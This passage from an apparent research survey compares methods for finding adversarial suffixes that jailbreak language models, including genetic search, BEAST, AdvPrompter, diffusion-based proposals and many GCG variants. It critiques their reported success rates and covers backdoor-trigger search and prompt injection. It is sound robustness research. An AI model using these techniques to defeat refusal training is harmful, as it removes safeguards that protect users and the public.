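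Genetic algorithms also change tokens at random, but they work on a population of suffixes instead of one. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023), the population starts as random tokens. To choose each parent, the program draws two suffixes at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover then cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their ends. For example, crossing *lamp river | seven kettle* with *sure lamp | river river* gives *lamp river river river* and *sure lamp seven kettle*. Random token replacements then alter the offspring, while the best fifth of the old population survives unchanged.

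This search needs only the text of the model's replies. A separate model converts each reply and the desired opening into lists of numbers, and the suffix scores well if the two lists are similar. This gives the search some guidance where it can't compute the token-forcing loss. Lapid and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on many requests, so they averaged each candidate's score over 50. With populations of 10 to 30 and 100 generations, a run took 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

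Their average success rates were 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna-7B and 97.8% to 98.7% on Llama-2-7B, depending on the model used for scoring. These figures need a lot of caution, because a reply counted as a success if it began with the target opening and contained no stock refusal phrase, and the researchers had told the model to use that opening whenever it knew the answer. Sitawarin and colleagues learned from the researchers that the Llama 2 tests also used a custom system message that made agreement more likely. Llama 2 is harder to attack than Vicuna in most other studies, but in this setup it complied with 16.3% of requests even without a suffix, compared with 0.6% for Vicuna.

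Each run made only 1,000 to 3,000 suffix evaluations (the number of queries divided by the 50 requests), which is another sign that the task was easy. Hayase and colleagues tried a different genetic method, AutoDAN, on the harder task of eliciting exact strings from Vicuna-7B, and it succeeded on one of 574 strings.

RAILS also relies on more than random swaps for its best results. The full method reached 80% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 42% for the stripped-down version in the same experiment, and up to 90.2% with more steps. It adds a loss that heavily penalizes any target token the model would not itself have chosen after the preceding ones, so the search must get the opening words right before it improves later ones. It also stores every suffix it tests. After the search, it takes the 50 with the lowest losses and 50 from different points in the run, generates replies to them, and uses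 a classifier to pick out those that worked. It then makes up to 20 final attempts.

The final attempts added only about two points and the new loss about three, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing among the stored suffixes. This step helps because a low loss does not guarantee an unsafe answer, but it also gives the attack many more chances to succeed. GCG produces a similar history of tested suffixes and could use the same step. Nurlanov and colleagues report 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG in their main results, but only RAILS used this step, and the GCG figure comes from earlier work.

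Random swaps make it easier for RAILS than for GCG to optimise a suffix on several models at once. GCG can add up gradients from several models only if they share a vocabulary, whereas RAILS can convert a candidate to text, tokenise it separately for each model and add up the losses. A suffix optimised this way on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 82.9% of requests, compared with 70.7% for one optimised on the best single source model.

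Ben-Tov and Sharif note that papers tend to test new search methods on different models and with different settings and additions, which makes it hard to tell how much the search itself contributes. *Claudini* addresses this in its comparison of 33 methods by removing the parts specific to getting past refusals, such as special losses and graders, and giving every method the same token-forcing task.

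### Random search and random guessing

Some papers include a "random" baseline that is much weaker than any of these methods. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses RandomToken, which replaces all ten suffix tokens with new random ones at every iteration until a suffix works. It ignores how close the failed suffixes came to working.

A random search builds on the best suffix it has found. Suppose a ten-word suffix works only if each position holds one particular word from a vocabulary of six, and each correct word lowers the loss. Drawing all ten words at random on each try succeeds about once in 60 million tries. A search that starts with every word wrong, changes one random word at a time and keeps each improvement needs about 176 tries on average. Real suffixes are more complicated, because many different ones can work and a token's effect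 depends on its neighbours. But if partial progress lowers the loss at all, a search that keeps it has a large advantage.

Howe and colleagues describe RandomToken as similar to GCG but without gradient guidance. It also lacks GCG's step-by-step improvement, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the gradient. They allowed RandomToken 1,280 iterations, matching the number of candidates GCG evaluates in ten rounds of 128. On three of their six classification tasks, GCG ran for only two rounds. If RandomToken does badly with this budget, that is very little evidence about how well RAL or RAILS works.

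*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the same baseline, running RandomToken for 500 iterations and GCG for ten rounds. The paper says RandomToken gets more iterations because each one takes much less compute. But GCG tested 128 candidates per round, so RandomToken tested fewer than half as many suffixes in total.

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on RandomToken examples and then attacked them with GCG. The training cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, but it helped larger models less. Training against random guesses therefore gave limited protection. Examples from a random search that keeps its progress might protect better, but the experiment did not include any.

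### The price of an unfiltered search

Supporters of gradients can reply that a search without a filter may need many more evaluations to find each useful swap. In the earlier example, where one swap in ten thousand lowers the loss and GCG's shortlist holds half of the useful ones, a random search would need about 60 times as many evaluations per useful swap. If the shortlist held only a tenth of the useful swaps, a random search would still need more than 12 times as many.

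The experiments on Vicuna and Llama 2 did not show a penalty this large. By the estimate above, Hayase and colleagues' search needed about 40% more queries without gradients, and the simplest version of RAILS roughly matched GCG with the same number of evaluations. Either useful swaps were much more common in those runs than the example assumes, or the shortlists contained far fewer of them. The penalty could still be large on harder targets, or late in a search when few improvements remain. Hayase and colleagues warned that, because GCG already requires a lot of computation, the extra queries needed without gradients could make the search impractical. They introduced the new way of choosing positions partly to offset those extra queries.

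Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this problem in a competition to find hidden backdoors in five language models. A secret trigger of 5 to 15 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,001, switched off each model's refusals. The researchers judged plain random search too inefficient, so they built their own filter. The models shared a base model, and trigger tokens were likely to have unusual embeddings because they appeared so often in the tampered training data. Comparing embeddings between models narrowed the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens for four models and 480 for the fifth.

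For a five-token trigger, a pool of 62 tokens leaves about 300 possible single-token swaps, compared with about 160,000 for the full vocabulary. Random search over the smaller pools produced the best overall score in the competition. This shows that a good filter need not use gradients, but also that random search can depend heavily on the filter. The team's submitted entry used gradient guidance for some models and scored slightly better than the purely random version.

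Another response to the gradient's weaknesses is to improve the filter. *TAO-Attack* still ranks swaps by gradient, but it checks whether a swap moves the embedding in the right direction before considering how far it moves.

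## The case for language-model proposals: drawing swaps from the logits

Gradient-based and random searches both tend to produce gibberish, because neither checks whether a new token fits the text around it. A third group of methods proposes only tokens that are reasonably probable at that position under a language model.

The search gets these proposals from computation it already does. To measure the loss of a suffix, the program runs the model on the whole prompt, and the model computes a next-token distribution at every position. The distribution computed just before a suffix token gives the probability of every token that could take its place, so one forward pass supplies possible replacements for all 20 positions. Cardoso and colleagues list it as an advantage that the pass that scores a candidate also provides the logits for the next round of proposals. As in random search, the program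 stores nothing for a backward pass.

To draw swaps from a model's logits, the searcher needs to read its probabilities for tokens in the user's message as well as for the target tokens. A searcher who can read only the target probabilities can use another model to propose swaps.

### What next-token probabilities measure

The proposal probabilities measure how well a token continues the user's message. The loss comes from later positions, where the reply begins, and measures how likely the model is to comply. A token can therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

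Suppose again that a toy model refuses requests for pancake recipes. The suffix is *fill the kettle with water*, and the search is looking for a replacement for *kettle*. The table gives invented figures for the five words in the vocabulary that could replace it.

| Word | Probability after *fill the* | Probability that *with water* follows | Token-forcing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kettle* (current) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
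| *bath* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.7 |
| *form* | 0.20 | 0.001 | 4.2 |
| *lamp* | 0.09 | 0.001 | 4.5 |
| *seven* | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.8 |

The program already has the first column of figures, because it ran the model on the current suffix. If it samples from them, it will usually propose *kettle* again or *bath*, which is slightly worse. It will propose *seven*, by far the best choice, in about one draw in a hundred, compared with one in five if it picked words uniformly at random.

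*Form* gets a high probability because people often fill in forms, though not with water. The model reads from left to right, so its prediction at this position can't take the later words into account. Bayes' rule shows how to include them:

p(v | left, right) ∝ p(v | left) × p(right | left, v)

where v is the word, and *left* and *right* are the text before and after it. Multiplying the two probability columns and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives *bath* 60%, *kettle* 40% and *form* 0.2%. An ordinary language model can calculate the second factor, but it needs a separate forward pass for each word. The search makes that pass when it measures a candidate's loss, so it can penalise *form* at that stage. It can't use the information to decide which candidates to measure.

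Neither calculation uses the last column. Taking the later text into account lowers the probability of *seven* to about 0.01%. The logits restrict the search to plausible text, and measured losses identify the useful swaps.

### Building a suffix from left to right

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), the method of Sadasivan and colleagues, avoids the problem of later text by starting with an empty suffix and adding tokens only at the end. It keeps a beam of k₁ partial suffixes. For each one, it samples k₂ different next tokens from the target model's probabilities, which gives k₁ × k₂ candidates, and it keeps the k₁ candidates with the lowest losses. When the suffixes reach a set length, it returns the best suffix found during the run.

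Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 2 and the beam holds *fill* and *pour*. The model suggests *the* and *every* after *fill*, and *the* and *seven* after *pour*. The four candidates have losses of 4.5, 4.1, 4.4 and 3.8, so the new beam is *fill every* and *pour seven*.

The model proposes tokens while the user's turn is still open. To measure the loss, the program adds the part of the chat template that ends the turn, so it tests the prompt in the form the model would receive.

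Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same value, k. Raising k makes the attack succeed more often, but it also makes the search slower, because each step has more candidates, and the prompts less readable, because the extra samples include less likely tokens. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds each, 89% in one minute and 98% in under three minutes. The best earlier method they tested reached 46% in one minute. They describe BEAST as 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks.

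These figures are good evidence of fast early progress on an easy target. Vicuna has weak safety training. The test was also lenient, because the researchers generated five replies to each prompt and judged them by searching for refusal phrases.

BEAST can't revise a token once it has added it, so it can recover from a poor first token only if the beam still holds a suffix that starts with a different one. Cardoso and colleagues give an example from their search for text that activates a chosen feature. Suppose the feature responds only to the token *foo*, and the program measures its activation at the last token. A search that can only append will keep adding *foo*, when it might do better to keep a single *foo* at the end and improve the tokens before it. The researchers therefore let their own beam search insert tokens in the middle as well.

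GCG found more strongly activating text than BEAST for 56% of 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. It did better in the model's early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT, which runs a beam search before mixing gradient-based and logit-based swaps, beat GCG on 70% of the features and BEAST on 84%. Some of that advantage may come from other parts of ADAPT, such as keeping several groups of texts separate, but the results suggest that the two kinds of proposal fail in different cases.

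### From gradient swaps to sampled swaps

Sampling from the logits also works for replacing tokens in an existing text. The clearest example is a pair of 2024 papers by the same researchers, who used gradients in the first and dropped them in the second.

The earlier method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), comes from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They wanted readable text that strongly activates a chosen neuron, so that people could work out what the neuron responds to. EPO shortlists swaps by gradient, as GCG does, but gives each text a score that includes its fluency:

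score = f(t) − λ × H(t)

where f(t) is the activation for text t, H(t) is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and λ sets how much fluency matters. The best λ varies from neuron to neuron. EPO therefore keeps eight texts at once and selects each of them with a different λ, from 0.1 to 10. At every step it makes 32 altered copies of each text, and then chooses the best of the 256 copies for each λ. With a single text and λ = 0, the method reduces to GCG.

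In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts that would make Pythia-12B predict the word *grand* next, and found that more fluent texts were less effective. The most fluent of the eight texts, with a perplexity of 47, left the logit for *grand* 2.25 below that of the leading alternative. A text with a perplexity of 115 put it 3.48 above, and raising the perplexity to 1,481 increased the lead only to 4.87. Most of the gain therefore came while the text was still fairly ordinary, since a perplexity of 121 is only one standard deviation above the average for 12-token extracts from the training data.

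Six months later, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, turned to searching for prompts that get past refusals, and replaced the gradient shortlist. To propose a swap, their program works as follows:

1. Choose a position in the text at random.
2. Sample k₂ different tokens from a language model's probabilities for that position, with k₂ set to 32 or 64.
3. Pick one of those tokens, giving each the same chance.
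4. Measure the loss of the text with that token in place.

The program makes 16 candidates per step, some of which insert or delete a token instead of swapping one.

Steps 2 and 3 give unlikely tokens a better chance than ordinary sampling would. If one token has a probability of 90%, ordinary sampling would propose it nine times out of ten and waste most of the measurements on it. A sample of 64 different tokens will almost certainly include that token, but the program then picks it only one time in 64. The rule therefore works much like GCG's, which also gives every token on a shortlist the same chance. Here, though, the shortlist contains plausible tokens instead of tokens that the gradient favours, and it changes from one draw to the next.

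Thompson and Sklar say they made the change to favour tokens that are likely under the target model. They do not argue that the gradient is uninformative. Sampling also removes two restrictions of EPO, which needs an objective with a gradient and can measure fluency with a second model only if that model uses the same tokenizer. Like RAILS, FLRT can work with models that use different tokenizers. When it attacks several models at once, it chooses one at random at each step to generate the proposals.

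FLRT proposes swaps without gradients, but it still needs white-box access. Its loss compares the target model with a copy fine-tuned to comply, and making that copy requires the weights. Thompson and Sklar changed the loss, the types of edit and the way the search stores its best texts along with the proposal rule, so FLRT's results don't show how much the sampled swaps contributed.

### Proposals from a different model

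The model that proposes tokens can be separate from the one under attack. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) uses a beam search similar to BEAST, but takes its candidate tokens from a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B. The searcher can prepend an instruction to this model's input to influence its proposals without including the instruction in the resulting text.

AdvDecoding takes the ten most likely tokens at each step instead of sampling, so it never considers less likely ones. In the kettle example, a program that always took the top three words would never test *seven*, whereas sampling would leave a small chance of testing it.

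AdvDecoding can combine scores from several models because it connects them through text. In one use, it aims to produce a document that a search system will retrieve for certain questions and that will then influence a chatbot's answer. One model measures how similar the document is to the questions, and another judges whether it is readable. These models tokenize text differently, which would block a gradient but does not stop a search that only compares scores.

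*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024), a method from Meta, addresses the weakness in the kettle example by training the model that makes the proposals. It starts with an untuned Llama 2 model, which builds suffixes one token at a time. For each of four partial suffixes, the program samples 48 different next tokens. It scores every candidate by its loss on the target model plus a penalty for unlikely text, then randomly picks four to continue, strongly favoring low scores. The researchers then fine-tune the proposing model on the suffixes this search finds, and repeat the two stages. The model gradually learns to give high probabilities to tokens that both lower the loss and fit the text. In the toy example, a few successful draws of *seven* would raise its probability above 1%.

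Before any of this training, the search produced worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a gradient-based method from Zhu and colleagues. (It shares its name with the genetic method that Hayase and colleagues tested.) AutoDAN also builds readable suffixes from left to right, but ranks possible tokens by both their probabilities and the gradient. As training went on, AdvPrompter's suffixes matched AutoDAN's and sometimes surpassed them. Paulus and colleagues conclude that token gradients are "not crucial", especially for readable text. They argue that the need to make sense already rules out most tokens, and that a gradient gives little information about the effect of jumping from one token to another.

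The argument is plausible, because a program can test most of the candidates when only a few dozen words would fit. But the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a trained proposer can make up for the missing gradient. It doesn't show that an untrained one can. AutoDAN's early lead may also not be due to the gradient, since for each new token AutoDAN tested 2,048 candidates, while AdvPrompter's four beams tested 192 in total.

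Training AdvPrompter takes about 16 hours on two high-end GPUs for a seven-billion-parameter target. It can then write a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds without search. This makes it useful for testing a model on many requests but a poor choice for testing a single one.

### Using the text on both sides

The most recent of these methods uses a diffusion language model. Such a model learns by filling in blanks at any position in a text, so its predictions depend on the words before and after the blank. In the kettle example, it would estimate the combined probabilities directly and give *form* a low one, without a separate pass for each word.

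*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic structure of GCG but takes its proposals from a diffusion language model. The search starts with 80 blanks and writes the whole prompt, instead of adding a suffix to a fixed request. At each step, it chooses 20 of the 80 positions at random, blanks out each one in turn and takes the 32 tokens that the model finds most likely there. It tests 64 of these 640 options and keeps the one with the lowest score.

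Early in the run, most of the prompt is still blank, and the target model can't process blanks. For each candidate token, the diffusion model therefore fills in all the blanks in a single pass. The program measures the loss of the completed draft, then discards everything except the token it was testing. When Turbal and colleagues deleted the blanks instead of filling them, the share of runs in which Llama-3-8B produced the exact target opening fell from 100% to 42%.

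Another of their tests confirms that plausibility alone does not lower the loss. They let the diffusion model propose tokens as usual but chose among the proposals at random instead of by measured loss. None of those runs reached the target. The lowest loss in an average run was 2.28, compared with 0.07 for the normal search.

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion also made faster progress than GCG. Its loss was close to zero after about 100 steps, while GCG's fell slowly and levelled off at about 0.29. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proposals. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion could rewrite the entire prompt, and its diffusion model had instructions about what kind of prompt to write, while GCG could change only a suffix. The researchers had also compressed the target model's weights to four bits each, which seems to have harmed GCG in particular. It succeeded on none of the test requests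 with the compressed model and on 25% with the original one. Each step of the diffusion method also took more than four seconds, so the first 100 took over seven minutes.

### Readable text and the tokens it excludes

Proposing likely tokens makes the text more natural, but less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues tested BEAST's output with two filters, one based on perplexity and the other on GPT-4o's rating of readability. They set each filter to catch 80% of BEAST's prompts for getting past refusals. The perplexity filter then also rejected 99% of ordinary user prompts, so BEAST's text looked normal by that measure. The readability filter rejected only 5% of ordinary prompts, because BEAST's text was made of likely tokens but did not make sense, which GPT-4o could easily detect.

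Thompson and Sklar ran into the same problem. Their search found texts that repeated a token dozens of times, because a word that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again. Other texts had low perplexity under the target model but made no sense to a human reader. Long prompts that started as random tokens ended up mixing languages, with a stretch of English next to one of French or Japanese. Each swap fitted the nearby tokens, but nothing in the proposal rule favoured a single language throughout. Thompson and Sklar got more coherent text by starting from an empty prompt or real writing, averaging perplexity over several models, and penalising repetition.

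Proposing likely tokens doesn't guarantee low perplexity. Turbal and colleagues normally add a perplexity penalty to the loss, and their prompts for Llama-3-8B then had an average perplexity of 78. Without the penalty, the average rose to 949, although the diffusion model was still making the proposals. Nine out of ten ordinary user prompts scored below 378 on the same model. The search can choose any of the 32 proposed tokens at a position, and the one that lowers the loss most is often near the bottom of the list. After many such choices, the surrounding text is itself odd, so the next proposals have a less coherent context to fit. Even so, 949 is far below the 90,000 or so and higher that Paulus and colleagues report for GCG, so much of the reduction in perplexity seems to come from the proposals and the rest from the penalty.

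The main objection to these methods is that the most effective tokens may be unlikely ones, like *seven* in the example. Unrestricted searches end in gibberish, but this is weak evidence for the objection. Gibberish texts vastly outnumber readable ones, so a search that favored neither would probably produce gibberish anyway.

The results of append-only searches are more worrying. Thompson and Sklar list published success rates on Llama-2-7B of 12% for BEAST and 56% for GCG, though the studies behind these figures used different graders. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 optimizers, BEAST and AdvDecoding lowered the loss less than most of the others. Append-only searches stop when the text reaches its full length, and some used less than a tenth of their allowed compute. They may therefore rank low more because they cannot go back and improve the text than because they choose likely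 tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues found more direct evidence that preferring fluent text can hurt the search. They added a fluency penalty to GCG and tested four strengths on 50 features, most of them hard. Stronger penalties led to weaker activations. But a penalty is stricter than a proposal rule, because it still counts against an unusual token after testing shows that the token is useful.

A gradient-based search can also miss likely tokens that would make good swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled swaps from the logits, many that improved the text had poor gradient estimates. Tokens that the gradient ranked near the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting. Limiting a search to likely tokens excludes some good swaps, as does limiting it to a gradient shortlist.

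A long, fairly natural prompt can leave the search more options than a short one made of arbitrary tokens, even with fewer choices at each position. Eighty positions with 32 likely tokens each allow about 10¹²⁰ texts, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for 20 tokens from the whole vocabulary. This comparison is rough because the 32 likely tokens at a position change with the surrounding text. Thompson and Sklar's results point the same way. They ran searches from prompts of different lengths until progress stopped, and the longer prompts reached lower values of a loss that counted both attack strength and fluency.

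## How much the gradient reveals about a swap

Hayase and colleagues consider the gradient a weak signal, and researchers who build on GCG mostly agree. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, call it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that a model handles abnormally, says GCG uses large batches to compensate for poor estimates. Most researchers have tried to improve the estimates without first measuring how poor they are.

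### Why a large jump spoils the estimate

The linear estimate is only the first term of a longer formula. Let d = e(b) − e(a) be the jump from the current token's embedding to the new one's. The actual change in the loss is

ΔL = d · g + ½ dᵀHd + further terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes along the way. Dropping everything after the first term is safe for a tiny jump, because halving d halves the first term but quarters the second. Tokens don't allow tiny jumps.

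In the earlier toy example, where *river* was the current token, the second term is the square of the change in y. For *seven*, y rises by 3, so the sum is −6 + 9 = +3, which is the measured change. For *lamp*, y rises by 1, so the sum is −3 + 1 = −2. The jump in y is three times as long for *seven* as for *lamp*, so the error is nine times as large.

*TAO-Attack* uses a standard bound on this error. If the slope never changes faster than some rate M, then ΔL is at most d · g + ½M|d|². Rearranging this shows that a swap is certain to lower the loss if

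|d| < 2|g| cos θ / M

where θ is the angle between the jump and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In the toy example M is 2. The limit is about 2.1 for *lamp*, which is only 1.4 away, and 2.0 for *seven*, which is 3 away. M is unknown for real models, so a search can't use the formula to pick safe swaps. But it separates two ways for a swap to fail, which are pointing in the wrong direction and going too far.

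The simplest response is to avoid swaps between distant tokens. *GlitchMiner* searches only among tokens near the current one, where the gradient estimate is accurate enough that large batches aren't needed.

### Measuring the error directly

There are few direct measurements. The most useful one would compare the share of shortlisted swaps that lower the loss with the share of random swaps that do, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for an attack on a chat model.

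Li, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li and colleagues cited earlier, came closest in *Faster-GCG*. They ran GCG for 100 steps with a one-token suffix. Every ten steps, they ranked the 64 shortlisted tokens by gradient and again by measured loss, which gave 640 pairs of ranks. The concordance correlation coefficient between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This coefficient should equal an ordinary rank correlation here because both rankings use the numbers 1 to 64. At that correlation, the candidate with the better gradient rank in a pair has the lower loss only about 51% of the time.

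This result is weaker evidence against using the gradient than it appears. A single run would produce only 640 pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. More importantly, the test covered only tokens that the gradient had already selected. Similarly, height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes one. If the estimated and actual changes follow a bell-shaped joint distribution over a vocabulary of 32,000, a correlation of 0.17 across the whole vocabulary would shrink to about 0.04 among the top 64 tokens. The measurement therefore shows that the order of the shortlist is nearly worthless, but it doesn't show that the shortlist itself is worthless.

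Cardoso and colleagues studied tokens both on and off the shortlist, but for a harmless task, activating features inside Gemma 2 2B. For 50 features, they revisited saved GCG runs and generated new swaps, including 64 at a time from shortlists of 1,024 tokens. Swaps from the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to improve the text, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. This matters because GCG adopts only the best of its candidates, so a few excellent swaps help more than many slightly good ones.

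When the researchers drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better gradient ranks accounted for more of the improvements. This is the relevant comparison for judging the value of a shortlist, and it favours the gradient. However, they report the result only as a chart, without a summary number, and a feature's activation may respond to swaps differently from the token-forcing loss.

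### Correcting for distance

To correct GCG's bias toward distant tokens, *TAO-Attack* starts by ranking tokens by direction alone, using

cos θ = −d · g / (|d| |g|)

and keeping the 256 best at each position. In the toy example, *lamp* scores 0.95 and *seven* 0.89, so *lamp* now ranks first. The program then samples from the shortlist, favouring tokens with large predicted drops in the loss.

In an ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing only this rule raised the attack success rate from 55% to 65% and reduced the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Sampling in the same way from GCG's own ranking left the rate at 55%, so the improvement came from the new ranking. Adding the rule to I-GCG, a variant by Jia and colleagues that can combine several swaps in one step, raised its rate from 65% to 75%. These gains may be unreliable because all the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a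 sample of 20 requests, and a ten-point gain would then be a difference of two requests.

Faster-GCG keeps the original estimate but adds a distance penalty, λ|d|. With λ = 2 in the toy example, the score for *seven* goes from −6 to 0 and the score for *lamp* from −3 to about −0.2, which again puts *lamp* first. In the test with a one-token suffix, the penalty raised the rank correlation from 0.044 to 0.285. At 0.285, the better-ranked of two candidates would have the lower loss about 60% of the time.

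Li and colleagues also tested the penalty in full attacks on Llama-2-7B, using 100 requests and 64 candidates per step. With everything else in Faster-GCG unchanged, the penalty reduced the final loss from 0.347 to 0.268 and raised the attack success rate from 59% to 66%. Tripling the penalty's strength eliminated the gain in success rate, so its strength has to be tuned by experiment.

The other Faster-GCG results help to explain why GCG gives every shortlisted token the same chance. GCG's ranking is too poor for favouring high-ranked tokens to help much. Faster-GCG draws those tokens more often, but with the uncorrected ranking this only reduced the final loss to 0.347, from 0.350 for plain GCG. With the distance penalty in place, it cut the loss from 0.309 to 0.268.

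Once the shortlist is complete, Faster-GCG still penalises long jumps, while the sampling in *TAO-Attack* favours them again. If both *seven* and *lamp* made the shortlist in the toy example, *TAO-Attack* would choose *seven* about 400 times as often as *lamp*. It therefore depends on the first filter being strict enough to remove tokens like *seven*.

### Averaging gradients over steps

Momentum Accelerated GCG (MAC), from Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, ranks tokens by a running average of gradients:

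m ← μm + (1 − μ)g

where g is the latest gradient and μ sets how much weight the older ones keep. With μ = 0.6, the latest gradient counts for 40% of the average and the one before it for 24%. With μ = 0, the method is plain GCG, so the researchers' tests isolate the effect of averaging.

Zhang and Wei describe MAC's averaging as a way to stabilise the search. For a single request, the gradient is the exact slope at the current suffix, so the error comes from relying on it too far from that suffix rather than from noise in the usual sense. Averaging could still help, because the earlier gradients come from slightly different suffixes and together cover a wider region. ARCA averages gradients for a similar reason, but it computes all of them for the current text, while some of MAC's come from suffixes the search has already replaced.

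The gains on single requests were small. In 20-step runs, the best setting raised the success rate from 75.0% to 76.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 83.8% to 87.2% on Mistral-7B. The standard deviation across random seeds ranged from about one percentage point to nearly five, so the Vicuna gain could be due to chance. Setting μ to 0.8 reduced the Vicuna rate to 72.4%.

With one suffix fitted to 20 requests, averaging raised the mean success rate on Vicuna from 38.1% to 48.6%, but the standard deviation across the five sets of requests was 9 points without averaging and 15 with it. The gain on Mistral was only three points. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that averaging over steps also averages over requests, since MAC's algorithm takes the requests one at a time and, without momentum, each step uses the gradient from a single request. The shared search of Zou and colleagues already averages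 over requests by adding up their gradients.

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports a larger benefit from momentum, which improved GCG's results by an average of 21% across several objectives. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is given to process.

### Choosing where to make the change

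A gradient may be good at identifying which token to replace even if it is poor at choosing the replacement. Li and colleagues built on this idea in Model Attack Gradient Index GCG (MAGIC), a faster variant of GCG that changes only tokens whose own derivative, e(a) · g, is positive.

The linear estimate suggests why this could work. The predicted change in loss at a position, averaged over every possible replacement, is (ē − e(a)) · g, where ē is the average embedding of the vocabulary. If ē is close to zero, this is roughly −e(a) · g, so a positive derivative means a typical replacement should lower the loss. Averaging over thousands of replacements may also cancel many of the errors in the individual estimates.

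On Llama-2-7B, MAGIC raised the success rate from GCG's 54% to 74% and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 334. But MAGIC also changes several tokens at once, and the researchers did not test its choice of positions separately. If nine positions qualify, each candidate changes three of them. In the same experiment, I-GCG's method of changing several tokens reached 72% in 418 steps without choosing positions this way. Most of the gain in success may therefore come from changing more tokens, while the choice of positions may mainly save steps.

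Knowing which position to change is probably still valuable. Hayase and colleagues roughly halved the number of queries by concentrating on one promising position per step. Their search needs about 20 measurements per step to find that position in a 20-token suffix, while MAGIC gets rougher information from a gradient it has already computed.

### Rescaling gradients inside the network

The strongest evidence that the gradient contains useful information comes from changing how the program computes it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, adapted a technique from attacks on image classifiers and called it the Language Skip Gradient Method (LSGM). (This is a third group, led by Qizhang Li and Yiwen Guo.)

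A language model processes text through a stack of modules. Each module computes an update R(z) from its input z and adds it to z, so the output is z + R(z). A skip connection carries z forward unchanged. In simplified notation, the derivative of the output is 1 + R′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection and R′(z) from the module. LSGM halves the module's term, giving 1 + 0.5R′(z). It does this only in the backward pass, so the measured losses stay correct.

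LSGM discounts the gradient each time it passes through a module, so a path through ten modules counts for about a thousandth of its normal weight. This deliberately makes the gradient inaccurate as a local slope, but it can make it a better guide to a large change such as a token swap. A skip connection is linear, so its derivative holds over any distance, whereas a module's derivative may hold only nearby.

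Li and colleagues found that the two parts of the gradient pointed in conflicting directions in most of the network. They then changed a suffix token and fed the resulting internal states back into the original run, either through a skip connection or through a module. The states carried by skip connections affected the loss much more.

The table compares plain GCG with the LSGM version. The first pair of columns gives the share of 100 requests for which the model produced the exact target string. The second pair gives the attack success rate according to HarmBench's classifier.

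| Model | Exact target, GCG | Exact target, LSGM | ASR, GCG | ASR, LSGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54% | 72% | 38% | 62% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73% | 93% | 74% | 88% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 60% | 75% | 59% | 64% |

The two methods differ only in the gradient, and correcting it raises the exact-target rate by at least 15 points on every model. The Llama and Mistral runs tested just 20 candidates per step. On Llama-2-7B, correcting the gradient helped more than testing 25 times as many candidates. Giving plain GCG its usual 512 candidates and longer shortlists raised its rate only to 60%, and increased the time per suffix from three minutes to 85.

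Reducing the skip connections' part of the gradient instead lowered both success rates to 0%. This suggests that the gradient contains some information about swaps, since distorting it should otherwise have made no difference.

The same researchers also measured where in the network the linear estimate becomes inaccurate. They altered suffix tokens at random, recorded the model's internal state at each layer and used the gradient at that layer to estimate the loss. From the 14th layer of Llama-2-7B onwards, the estimate's correlation with the measured loss was above 0.8, so much of the error seems to arise in the earlier layers. A search can't easily use the more accurate estimates from later layers, because it would have to run every candidate through the earlier layers first, which is work that a shortlist is meant to avoid.

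A second repair, LILA, replaces one part of the gradient, the derivative for one token's internal state at a middle layer, with the change in that state since the start of the run. This raised the exact-target rate on Llama-2-7B from 54% to 70%, and combining it with LSGM gave 87%. Applying the same replacement to the whole layer reduced the rate to 44%, so an observed change isn't always a better guide than the derivative.

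### What a weak filter is worth

Even without these repairs, a gradient with a weak signal may still be useful. Suppose a gradient shortlist only doubles the share of candidates that lower the loss. The table shows the chance that a step with 512 candidates finds at least one improvement.

| Share of random swaps that help | Random candidates | Share doubled by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
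| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10% |

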